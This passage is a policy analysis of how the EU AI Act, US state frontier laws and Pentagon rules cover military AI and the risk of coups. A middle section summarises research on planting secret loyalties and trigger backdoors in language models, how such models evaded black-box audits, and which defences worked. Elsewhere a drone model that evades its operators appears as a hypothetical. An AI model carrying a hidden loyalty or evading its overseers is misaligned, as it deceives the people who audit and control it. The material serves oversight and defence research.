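A developer might instead train its public model further on military documents and deliver the result only to a defence ministry. If the result counts as a new model, the developer could more easily argue that it falls outside the Act, because only the ministry receives it.

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to develop a model from the start of its main training run, before or after release, as development of the same model. The military version would therefore count as the same model as the public version. The developer would have to update the documentation to cover the military training and include the new version in its risk assessment.

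The developer could object that it delivered a finished AI system exclusively for defence, and that Article 2(3) excludes such systems. That would answer a complaint under the Act's rules for AI systems, but would not clearly answer one about the model inside the system. Still, this case is harder than the ordinary contract, because the disputed changes exist only in a product civilians cannot buy.

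Providers also have to assess systemic risks only at Union level, so the Act might not require them to assess the risks of a version supplied only to American forces in the United States, even if the public version is on sale in Europe.

If a ministry further trains a model it has bought, the European Commission would normally treat the ministry as a provider only if the changes took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few modifications come close to that threshold. Below it, the original developer would remain the only provider, and might not know what the ministry had taught the model. A ministry could therefore train a purchased model to obey the president without taking on any duties as its provider.

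When the developer does the training, it should have the best evidence of what changed, in the training data, the instructions it received and the results of tests before delivery, though some of this may be classified. The AI Office could demand the updated documentation and try to evaluate the military version, but it might need the ministry's permission to see either. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The AI Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. This may reassure a ministry, but it does not oblige the ministry to cooperate.

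### A model that a state never markets

A defence ministry that trains its own model from scratch and uses it on its own computers, without supplying it to anyone else, has no duties under Articles 53 or 55 on the ordinary reading. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, but a provider must place a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity.

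Read literally, however, recital 97 could extend these duties to a ministry that trained a very large model and built its own intelligence system around it. As summarised in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the recital also counts a model as marketed if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It exempts some purely internal uses, but not those of models with systemic risk.

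A court would probably reject that reading. It extends a recital beyond the commercial activity that the article requires, and it relies on the putting into service of a system that Article 2(3) excludes. The claim of national competence is also strongest here, because the state is acting for itself and the Act would impose duties on it directly.

The law is less clear if a company trains the model for the ministry. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure, as a contractor might on delivery. But in another example, someone who commissions a model and then markets it is the provider. The ministry commissions the model but never markets it, so a contractor could argue that the model has no provider under the Act.

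Many military models would be too specialised to count as general-purpose, so these questions would not arise for them. The Commission does not count a model that can only transcribe speech or play chess as general-purpose, however much computing power went into it. A model that only finds missile launchers in satellite images would presumably fall outside the definition too.

The ministry and its contractor would hold all the evidence about a model like this. The AI Office could ask the contractor whether the model was general-purpose and whether anyone had marketed it, but if the answer was no, the Office would have little basis for demanding more. The exclusion for development before release would also apply until someone released the model.

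Regulators might see the technology only if someone later adapted it for civilian use. In the Tech Policy Press article *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi argues that by then it is too late to fully examine how developers collected the data and trained the models. The article also gives the opposing view that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards.

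### Could a developer find a secret loyalty?

The risk that a model has a secret loyalty is the best reason to regulate its developer even when the customer is an army. Someone inserts the loyalty before delivery, while the developer still has the training data and the model, and the army may be unable to discover it later.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that current models lack the intelligence and awareness of their situation that a sophisticated secret loyalty would require, but might gain them soon. Backdoors that respond to a trigger phrase are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

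An attacker can also make a backdoor respond only when two triggers appear together, one of which never occurs in the developer's tests, so months of testing could miss it. In a military model, the untested trigger might be the name of a particular unit.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a limited secret loyalty to see whether auditors could detect it. They trained three sizes of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 60,000 artificial conversations each. The models learned to encourage political violence or sabotage if a user already held extreme views and acting on those views would help one particular politician. To keep the loyalty hidden, the researchers also included similar conversations about other politicians in which the model refused.

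After training, the models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of new conversations of the right kind. They almost never showed loyalty to a different politician, and they behaved much like the original models in ordinary conversations.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty without looking inside the model. These included asking the model about it directly and writing the start of an incriminating answer for the model to continue. All five methods failed completely when the auditor did not know which politician the model served, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result was 17 per cent, from asking one of the models directly. Petri, a tool that automates such audits, also could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals without the name.

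This is discouraging for the model evaluations that Article 55 requires, at least if developers only study what a model says. Only the head of state, some ministers and generals, and the developer's own leaders could plausibly use a military model to seize power, so an auditor could test for loyalty to each of them. But most attempts failed even with the right name, and the auditor would also have to guess what circumstances activated the loyalty.

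Looking inside the model may work better. Lamerton and Roger did not try this, but they describe earlier studies that did. In a 2025 study, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. Methods that break down a model's internal activity into interpretable features could recover the objective, while direct questioning failed under realistic conditions. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple tests of internal activity could detect "sleeper agents", but nobody knows whether this would work on a model trained to defeat the tests.

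Checking the training data was the most promising defence that Lamerton and Roger tested. They mixed harmful conversations into ordinary ones and used another AI model to rate how concerning each conversation in a sample of 100 was. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven that received the highest rating came from the harmful set. When about one in 32 was harmful, one of the three that received the highest rating did. A single suspicious conversation could be enough to start an investigation, but newer techniques can hide an unwanted trait in data that looks innocent.

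These results come from small models and few tests, and the loyalty involved was much cruder than the kind Forethought fears. Lamerton and Roger's models encouraged users to commit violence, which ought to be easier to notice than a planning system that slightly favours one general. The models also became less consistent in tests with Petri, so a better-trained model might be more useful to a plotter, though perhaps also easier to detect.

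Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting model weights with strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect disloyal employees. These measures could stop a foreign spy from changing a model, or show afterwards who had done it. They would do much less against a chief executive who could authorise the training, choose who reviewed the data and tell the security team that the work was a confidential government project.

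Internal controls would therefore need to bind the company's leaders as well. For example, a developer could require several people to approve each training run and let staff outside the project inspect the data. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not list these controls. A developer could also run ordinary safety tests without looking for a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main technical defences underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives will fix this.

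The AI Office could provide the outside scrutiny that a company under a dishonest leader would lack. Under Article 92, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access beyond the public interface, including to source code. It could then combine tests of the model's internals with the developer's records of its training data. But it would have to examine the version the army receives, because a loyalty added during the final military training would not be in the public model.

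### After delivery to a classified network

Article 55 calls for developers to keep managing risk after release. Ordinarily, a developer can study how people use its model, notice new kinds of misuse and change the safeguards. But once an army has copied the model onto a closed network, the developer may learn only what the army chooses to share about its use.

A developer's duty to report serious incidents could cover some of what soldiers did with a model during a coup, because the term includes deaths and serious breaches of fundamental-rights law as well as cyberattacks on the developer. But the developer can report only the incidents it learns about, and Article 2(3) excludes military users from the duty of deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents.

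If the developer runs the model for the army on a classified cloud service, employees with security clearance might see some of what the army does with it. But they might be forbidden to tell their own safety team, let alone the AI Office.

The AI Office's powers weaken in the same way. In its August 2026 requests, the Office asked developers how they monitor models after release, and a developer could truthfully answer that it does not monitor the copies on classified networks. A recall would take the model off the market, but the developer might have no technical way to disable a copy on an army's own servers, and the Act could not require the army to stop using it.

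The AI Office could still treat this loss of visibility as a risk in itself. The European Commission expects a developer's safeguards to be effective and proportionate to the systemic risk throughout the model's life. It could reasonably argue that before handing over a version of a model that it won't be able to inspect again, a developer should test that version more thoroughly, search it and its training data for hidden loyalties, and keep an identical copy so that investigators can examine it later with better tools.

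## What do the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois leave out?

In one respect, the frontier laws are harder for a military supplier to escape than the AI Act, because their duties apply to a company whoever its customers are. But all three states exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so a developer that sells to the Pentagon does not have to look for the dangers such activity creates.

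The table compares the California text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) with the New York text from the New York State Legislature and the Illinois text from the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes risk from lawful federal activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives way to a conflicting federal contract | Yes, under section 5(d) | No | No such clause in its AI provisions |
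| Lets developers redact published documents for national security | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the auditor sees the full version |
| Applies the federal exclusion to whistleblowers' reports | Yes | The Act has no whistleblower rules | Yes |
| Treats government agencies as developers | Unclear, because it does not define "person" | No | No |

### What the exclusion removes

The exclusion makes little difference in ordinary warfare. A model's unsupervised violence counts only if the same act by a human would be a crime such as murder, and a soldier who lawfully kills an enemy fighter does not commit murder.

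The exclusion matters more for cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. The definition covers cyberattacks whether or not they are crimes, so without the exclusion a developer might have to consider the risk that US Cyber Command would use its model to attack a foreign power grid. The clause on nuclear weapons also does not distinguish terrorists from government laboratories, such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the federal government.

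The definition is less clear when a lawful operation goes wrong. Suppose an army lawfully deploys an armed drone, and the model inside it evades its operators' control and kills 60 people. The developer could argue that the risk came from the army's lawful activity. A state attorney general could answer that it came from the model, since the army never intended to lose control. The attorney general has the better argument, because the definition starts from what the developer does and lists evasion of control separately.

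The same argument applies if the developer's staff give the model a secret loyalty, because a model that secretly serves someone else is arguably evading its user's control. A developer might therefore have to consider this risk even in a model it sells to the Pentagon, if the foreseeable harm is large enough.

### How California added the exclusion

California's bill did not yet contain the exclusion in July 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 11 September, lists the exclusion among several changes that narrowed the bill after the committee's earlier vote. Legislators also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules.

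The analysis says these changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". It gives no separate reason for excluding lawful federal activity and does not say who asked for the exclusion. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the risk summaries that companies send to the state. The parts of their letter quoted in the analysis do not mention federal use of AI.

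Legislators had little time to consider the new text. They amended the bill on 5 September, and the committee warned on 11 September that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed it on 12 September. The Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025).

Another change may matter more for seizures of power. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the July version counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final version counts only harm from a single incident. A takeover that lasts several weeks and kills a few people each day looks more like a scheme than an incident.

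The committee knew that AI could help people abuse power. Its analysis quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who warns that those who control powerful systems might use them to "suppress dissent". But the bill's list of dangerous conduct does not include suppressing dissent, so the bill would not have covered it even without the federal exclusion.

### What counts as lawful?

A president who sends troops to close Congress is acting unlawfully, so the exclusion does not cover the risk. Immunity from prosecution would not make his actions lawful. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from criminal prosecution for official acts, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that this would protect a president who organised a military coup to stay in power.

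Read literally, the three laws require a large developer to consider foreseeable unlawful use of its model by federal officials, just as it must consider misuse by criminals. But the developer makes its assessment before that use occurs, and officials rarely acknowledge that an order is illegal when they give it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel tells the executive branch what the law allows, and agencies generally treat its opinions as binding. In 2002, the office approved interrogation methods that included waterboarding. It withdrew its main opinion on torture two years later.

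A domestic deployment in June 2025 shows how hard it could be for a developer to apply the word "lawful". After protests over immigration raids, President Trump took control of about 4,000 members of the California National Guard against the governor's wishes and sent troops to Los Angeles, along with about 700 Marines.

There is no sign that a frontier model played an important part. But suppose the troops had brought armed drones that ran on a commercial model and could fire without human approval, and the developer thought that an error could kill more than 50 people in a crowd. To know whether it could ignore this risk, the developer would have had to follow the litigation:

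- On 12 June, a federal judge ruled that the president had taken control of the Guard illegally. An appeals court suspended the ruling within hours.
- On 19 June, the appeals court let the president keep control while the case continued, because it thought he had probably acted within his authority.
- On 2 September, after a trial in August, the original judge ruled that the troops had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally bars the armed forces from enforcing civilian law. The government appealed.
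- On 23 December, in a similar case about Chicago, the Supreme Court refused to let the president deploy the Guard there while that case continued. It found that the government had not identified a legal authority for the deployment.

The courts were also answering different questions. A president might have the authority to call up the Guard even if the soldiers then break the law by policing the streets. The developer would have to decide whether the relevant "activity" was the call-up or the policing.

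Asking the customer would not have helped much, because the developer would probably have heard the same advice that commanders did. Evidence at the August trial showed that commanders were told a "constitutional exception" let troops do things the Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids, such as controlling crowds.

A careful developer could avoid the legal question by testing whether the drones might fire on a crowd, regardless of who gave the order or whether it was legal. But if the developer wants to keep a large defence contract, the exclusion gives it a reason not to run that test. If a state attorney general later sued over the missing assessment, the state might have to prove that the federal operation was unlawful, perhaps without access to classified evidence. The developer could also argue that its public statements about risk were reasonable and made in good faith, and having relied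 on the government's lawyers would support that defence.

### When a federal contract overrides California's law

Under section 5(d), SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The law does not define that phrase. It most naturally means that the developer cannot obey both the law and the contract, so a contract that merely makes compliance more expensive should not count.

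California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a substantially modified frontier model available to a customer, even if that version was made only for the Pentagon. If the contract forbids the company to reveal that the version exists, even a heavily redacted report might break the contract, in which case the contract would override the duty to publish. A contract that simply allows "any lawful use" would not prevent the company from publishing a report.

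A conflict between a federal contract and SB 53 could also affect safeguards. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its models will always refuse to carry out cyberattacks without supervision, but a Pentagon contract requires a version that does not refuse. Breaking the framework normally violates SB 53, but the contract would override that rule under section 5(d). The developer might not need the override, because it could instead change its framework and publish a justification within 30 days, which would at least leave a public record.

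Section 5(d) lets a federal agency and a company suspend part of a state law by private agreement. The contract does not have to be classified, and the term that conflicts with the law does not have to be necessary for national security. The parties also have no duty to tell California. A company might be happy to accept a term that removed a duty it disliked.

The New York and Illinois laws could limit the effect of California's exception. They make no exception for conflicting contracts, so a developer that operates in all three states would still have to meet their requirements unless federal law overrides them. Because companies usually publish one framework for every state, the public could then read what California had allowed the company to leave out. But neither state's framework requirements have taken effect yet.

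### Secrecy and whistleblowers

Even where a duty applies, the public may learn little about military use. Developers can redact their published documents for national security or to comply with federal law. They must describe what they removed and why, but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits.

State officials do not necessarily see more. They receive summaries of risks from internal use, but these cover the company's own use of its models, not the Pentagon's. In Illinois, the state receives a redacted version of the audit report, and the company may forbid the auditor to copy the unredacted documents or take notes.

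A worried employee may therefore be the state's best source of information. California and Illinois protect employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious public danger resulting from catastrophic risk. But the federal exclusion limits this protection too, because California repeats it in its whistleblower rules and Illinois uses one definition of catastrophic risk throughout its Act. An engineer who reports a lawful but very dangerous military project therefore cannot rely on either state's protection.

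An engineer who suspects that the project is unlawful is in a better position, because he needs only reasonable cause for his belief. In the Los Angeles example, the first ruling against the president would have given him that cause. But he would also need reason to expect mass casualties or enormous property damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that this high and uncertain threshold could discourage people from reporting. It adds that the Labor Commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can sue.

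New York's frontier law has no whistleblower rules, but its general employment law may protect an engineer better than California's. According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York protects contractors as well as employees and covers reports of substantial dangers to public health and safety even if only one person is at risk.

None of these laws lets someone give classified information to a state attorney general, and doing so could be a federal crime. California and Illinois also protect reports to a federal authority, but that protection would be of limited use in a self-coup, when an engineer might not know which federal officials were involved.

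### Who counts as a developer?

Under all three laws, a frontier developer must be a "person", which New York and Illinois define as only individuals and nongovernmental organisations. If the Pentagon trained its own frontier model, it would have no duties under either state's law. California does not define "person", but its courts usually do not apply such general terms to public bodies when that would interfere with their sovereign powers. In any case, a state could not regulate the Pentagon in this way.

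Defence contractors are private, but most would also fall outside the laws. A contractor that buys a model and trains it further does not become a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. A company that trains a fleet of robots to obey only the president may therefore have no duties under these laws. Trade groups asked California to state that the original developer is not responsible for such changes either. Legislators did not add this to the bill, so it is uncertain whether the original developer is responsible.

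In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Companies often keep their use of computing power secret, so there may have been more.

### Governors and foreign armies

The exclusion covers only the federal government. If a governor planned to use state police and armed drones against a state legislature, a developer could not exclude the risk by arguing that the governor's actions were lawful.

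This leads to odd results for the National Guard, which normally serves under a governor but which the president can sometimes take over. In September 1957, Governor Orval Faubus used the Arkansas National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower then took control of the same soldiers to stop them from blocking the students. If those soldiers had used AI, the exclusion could have applied only after Eisenhower took control. Guard members can also serve under a governor's command with federal funding, and the laws do not specify whose activity that is.

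The exclusion does not cover foreign governments either. An American developer that sells a model to another country's army must consider the same catastrophic risks as if it sold to a bank, including risks from lawful military operations. On paper, the frontier laws therefore cover more of the risks from a coup abroad than from one in Washington.

### How much exclusion does the Constitution require?

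States have good reason to be careful here, because the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause places valid federal law above state law. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not tax the federally chartered Bank of the United States, because a state that could tax federal institutions could destroy them. Courts have developed this decision into a doctrine called intergovernmental immunity, which bars states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or the people it deals with.

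In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky needed clear permission from Congress before it could require army bases and other federal facilities to obtain state air-pollution permits. California would need the same kind of permission to order the Pentagon to write a safety framework.

Companies that sell to the government have less protection from state law. North Dakota required out-of-state suppliers of alcohol to military bases to file monthly reports and label their bottles. The federal government objected that this raised its costs, but the Supreme Court narrowly upheld both rules in *North Dakota v. United States* (1990). The frontier laws' reporting duties look similar, and they apply to all large developers. A law that covered only military suppliers would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court struck down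 a workers' compensation law because it applied only to people doing federal work at a nuclear site.

A state also cannot use its power over a company to control a federal decision. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that a contractor building on an Air Force base did not need a state licence, because the federal government had already judged it fit for the job. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court applied this principle to California's ban on private immigration detention and found the ban probably unconstitutional because it stopped the federal government from using contractors. A state that required its own approval before a developer could supply a model to the army would probably lose in court too.

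These cases do not seem to require an exclusion as broad as the one the three states chose. They suggest that a state may not regulate federal agencies, block their purchases or demand classified information. It is much less clear that a state must let a company ignore a foreseeable danger in its own risk assessment because the customer is federal. Legislators could have protected military secrets and federal decisions with a narrower clause, without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. A court might still object if a state fined a developer for removing a safeguard at the Pentagon's request, since the fine would pressure a federal decision.

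The word "lawful" fits the constitutional rule fairly well. In 1889, federal marshal David Neagle shot a man dead in California while protecting a Supreme Court justice, and the state charged him with murder. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court ordered his release because federal law authorised him to protect the justice and he had done only what was necessary and proper. The decision does not protect federal officers who exceed their authority, such as soldiers who kill legislators during a coup.

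States may also want to avoid provoking the federal government. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers "onerous" and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with restrictive laws, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026). The order came after California passed SB 53, so it wasn't the reason California added the exclusion, but it makes removing the exclusion riskier.

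### Colorado and Texas

Colorado tried a different approach in its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, which was written to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. As passed, it excluded work under contracts with the Defense Department, the Commerce Department or NASA, unless the AI system helped make decisions about employment or housing. A contractor would not need to predict whether a court would find the federal activity lawful, but the exclusion would also cover unlawful work. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

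Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, has no general exclusion for defence. Its restrictions on public bodies, including a ban on social scoring, apply only to state and local government and so do not affect the Pentagon. The Act also forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system with the "sole intent" of infringing someone's constitutional rights. A company that built a system to help a president arrest his opponents could usually defeat a charge of sole intent by claiming that the system had another purpose, such as finding criminals.

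### If the states deleted the exclusion

Deleting the words "lawful activity of the federal government" from the three states' laws would be useful in the most violent cases, because a developer could no longer avoid a risk assessment by pointing to the government's legal advice. In the Los Angeles example, the developer would have to consider whether the drones might kill dozens of people, whatever the courts decided about the deployment.

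But most coups and self-coups would still fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Nobody died during President Yoon's attempt in South Korea. Turkey's failed coup in 2016 killed about 250 people, not counting the plotters, so a similar attempt could exceed the threshold of 50 deaths. Even then, a developer could argue that shootings in different places were separate incidents. All three laws also exclude losses in the value of shares, so a fall in share prices after a coup would not bring it within the definition.

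The conduct in a coup may also fall outside the definition, which lists murder, assault, extortion and theft, but not insurrection, unlawful detention or obstruction of a legislature. It would probably not cover robots that locked the doors of a parliament without injuring anyone, or AI that read opponents' messages, chose which protesters to prosecute or replaced officials who refused illegal orders.

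The definition also leaves a gap when humans stay in control. The Institute for Law & AI interprets it as excluding any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs the model to commit, at any scale. That may go slightly too far, because the test is whether there was meaningful human oversight, and a general who gave a robot army one order and then stopped watching might not provide it. But if a plotter supervised his robots closely, their crimes would fall outside the definition, unless the robots were helping him make or release a weapon of mass destruction. A robot with a singular loyalty to him would not be evading its user's control, since it would be doing what he wanted.

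To cover an attempt like Yoon's, legislators would have to change the casualty threshold and the list of conduct. The federal exclusion might then matter less than it first appears, because closing a parliament by force is unlawful anyway.

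## What rules already govern AI in the armed forces?

Armed forces that AI laws don't cover must still follow other rules. In the United States, presidents and defence secretaries wrote most of the rules on military AI and can change them without a vote in Congress. The statutes on using troops at home are harder to change, but Congress wrote them with human soldiers in mind.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

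The Pentagon's main rule on armed AI is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The weapons it covers include those that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This standard does not require a person to approve each shot, and according to Breaking Defense, the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

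Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. They check, for example, that engineers have tested the weapon realistically and that lawyers have reviewed it. If the military need is urgent, the deputy defence secretary can waive this approval but not the legal review.

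The Department of Defense wrote the directive to make failures of these weapons, such as a robot firing on a crowd by mistake, rarer and less harmful. A robot that blocks the doors of Congress on the president's orders isn't failing in this sense, because it is doing what its commander intended, so it could pass every test. The reviewers could still ask whom the weapon obeys and refuse to approve it, but the president can dismiss them. The directive is more useful against a hacker or a loyalty secretly built into the weapon, since it requires protection against tampering.

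The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or software that is not part of a weapon. A government could therefore use AI to read its opponents' messages, break into a court's computers or replace civil servants without review under the directive.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version has appeared publicly, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

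Congress has added some reporting duties. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive. *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists a rule on waivers among the notable provisions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. According to AGORA's summary, the Pentagon must report each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons for it and its expected duration. A self-coup could be over in a night, so the committees might not learn of a waiver until afterwards.

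### The prohibited uses that Trump withdrew

In October 2024, President Biden issued a national-security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, with a framework that prohibited some uses. Agencies could not use AI to profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's political identity from biometric data alone. They also could not remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies had to inventory other high-impact uses and assess their risks.

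The ban on tracking people for exercising their rights came closer to forbidding AI surveillance of a political opposition than anything in Directive 3000.09. But it applied only when tracking was based "solely" on the exercise of those rights, and an agency could usually name a second reason for watching someone.

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, which presumably ended the framework too. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Much of what the framework banned was probably unconstitutional already,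 so losing it may make little legal difference. But an analyst who wants to object to an order can cite a specific ban more easily than a general promise to obey the law.

The new memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The limit on modifications would make it harder for a company to add a secret loyalty after delivery, but the ban on disabling systems would also stop a developer from switching off a president's robots during a self-coup.

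Civilian agencies follow separate memoranda from the White House budget office. The current one, M-25-21 of April 2025, requires testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact AI. Like the Biden-era memorandum it replaced, it excludes national security systems. By statute, these include systems used for intelligence work, commanding troops and operating weapons, but not routine office software such as payroll. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a separate policy for these systems, consistent with M-25-21 to the extent "appropriate", and a classified annex. Both were due in early September, and no public version of the policy has appeared.

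The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is still in effect, and it puts speed first. It commits the department to becoming an "AI-first" force and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. In a speech at SpaceX that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ.

The Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, of which there are six, have little force against that. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's recent review, pointed out that they are a memo, not a department instruction. The division that teaches staff about them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon did not expect to fill the rest.

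### Troops at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. A federal judge found that the troops in Los Angeles had violated it. The Act does not cover National Guard units under a governor's command. The president always commands the Guard of the District of Columbia, where Congress sits, and the Justice Department has long maintained that the Act does not cover that force when it serves as a militia.

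It is also unclear how the Act applies to machines. During the 1973 siege at Wounded Knee, South Dakota, the army lent equipment to the federal agents surrounding Native American activists. In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), a federal judge held that using "any part of the Army" meant using its personnel, not its equipment. If the Pentagon lent armed robots to a federal police agency, the government could argue that no soldier was enforcing the law. A court might reply that the robot, unlike a borrowed vehicle that needs a driver, does the soldier's job. The government could make the same argument about another statute, which forbids officials to station "troops or armed men" at polling places.

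The largest exception to the Posse Comitatus Act is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws enacted from 1792 onwards. The president may send troops into a state at its request, as President George H. W. Bush did in Los Angeles in 1992 when the governor asked for them. He may also send them without a request if he considers that unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Eisenhower did this at Little Rock, against the governor's wishes.

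In the Insurrection Act, Congress did not define "insurrection" or "domestic violence", limit how long troops can be deployed, or require its own approval for a deployment. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), a case about a governor's use of troops, it held that courts can review what troops do once they are deployed.

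The Insurrection Act lets a president enforce the law, not suspend it, so closing Congress would still be illegal. But a president could use the Act to put troops or robots in position lawfully, days before anyone gave them an illegal order.

Surveillance law has a similar weakness. In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Nixon administration's claim that national security allowed it to tap domestic groups' phones without a warrant. Congress then required court orders for most foreign-intelligence wiretaps inside the country and barred officials from treating an American as a foreign agent solely because of protected speech. These rules mainly limit how agencies obtain information. They are much looser about how an agency uses records it already holds or buys from data brokers, and AI lets agencies read those records with little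 human labor.

People under surveillance may also struggle to challenge it in court. In the 1960s, the army compiled files on anti-war protesters and other civilians. When some of them sued, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) because they could show only that the monitoring discouraged them from speaking, not that it had caused them a more specific harm.

### The duty to refuse

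American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can use obedience as a defense only if he did not know the order was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. A court-martial rejected that defense in 1971, when it convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam.

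The duty to refuse illegal orders is clearest when soldiers are told to commit a massacre. In a self-coup, a soldier may receive an order that doesn't look criminal, such as closing a bridge or guarding a building. Refusing is also risky. In November 2025, six members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence agencies made a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called it seditious, and the Pentagon began investigating one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain.

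Military criminal law applies to people, so a machine has no duty to refuse orders. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor NSPM-11 requires designers to build in such a duty. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", which a designer could take as a reason to make a robot reject illegal orders. But no public rule specifies how the robot should recognize an illegal order or whose interpretation of the law it should apply.

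When an AI system carries out an order, the duty stays with the person who gave it and with those who authorise, arm, launch or could switch off the machines. A commander cannot escape liability by blaming the software. But fewer people are involved than if soldiers carried out the order, and some do their part before its purpose is clear. For example, a technician who loads a patrol route has not received a manifestly unlawful order, even if the drones surround parliament the next day.

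The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse to take part. Suppose that a plan fails if any one of *n* essential people refuses, and that each refuses independently with probability *q*. The chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 10 per cent, that chance is about 0.5 per cent for a plan that needs fifty people and 59 per cent for a plan that needs five. These numbers are invented, and real officers watch one another, as Naunihal Singh's theory of coups predicts, so their decisions are not independent. Still, a plotter who automates forty-five of the fifty jobs greatly improves the plan's chances without having to persuade anyone.

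Automation would also weaken quieter forms of refusal. In Seoul, soldiers and police hindered Yoon's self-coup partly by working slowly. That tactic works only if nothing happens until a person acts. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 and did not publish. The doctrine describes expected future systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors them, whereas humans initiate them now. An officer with doubts would then have to stop the machine openly and in time. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

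The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

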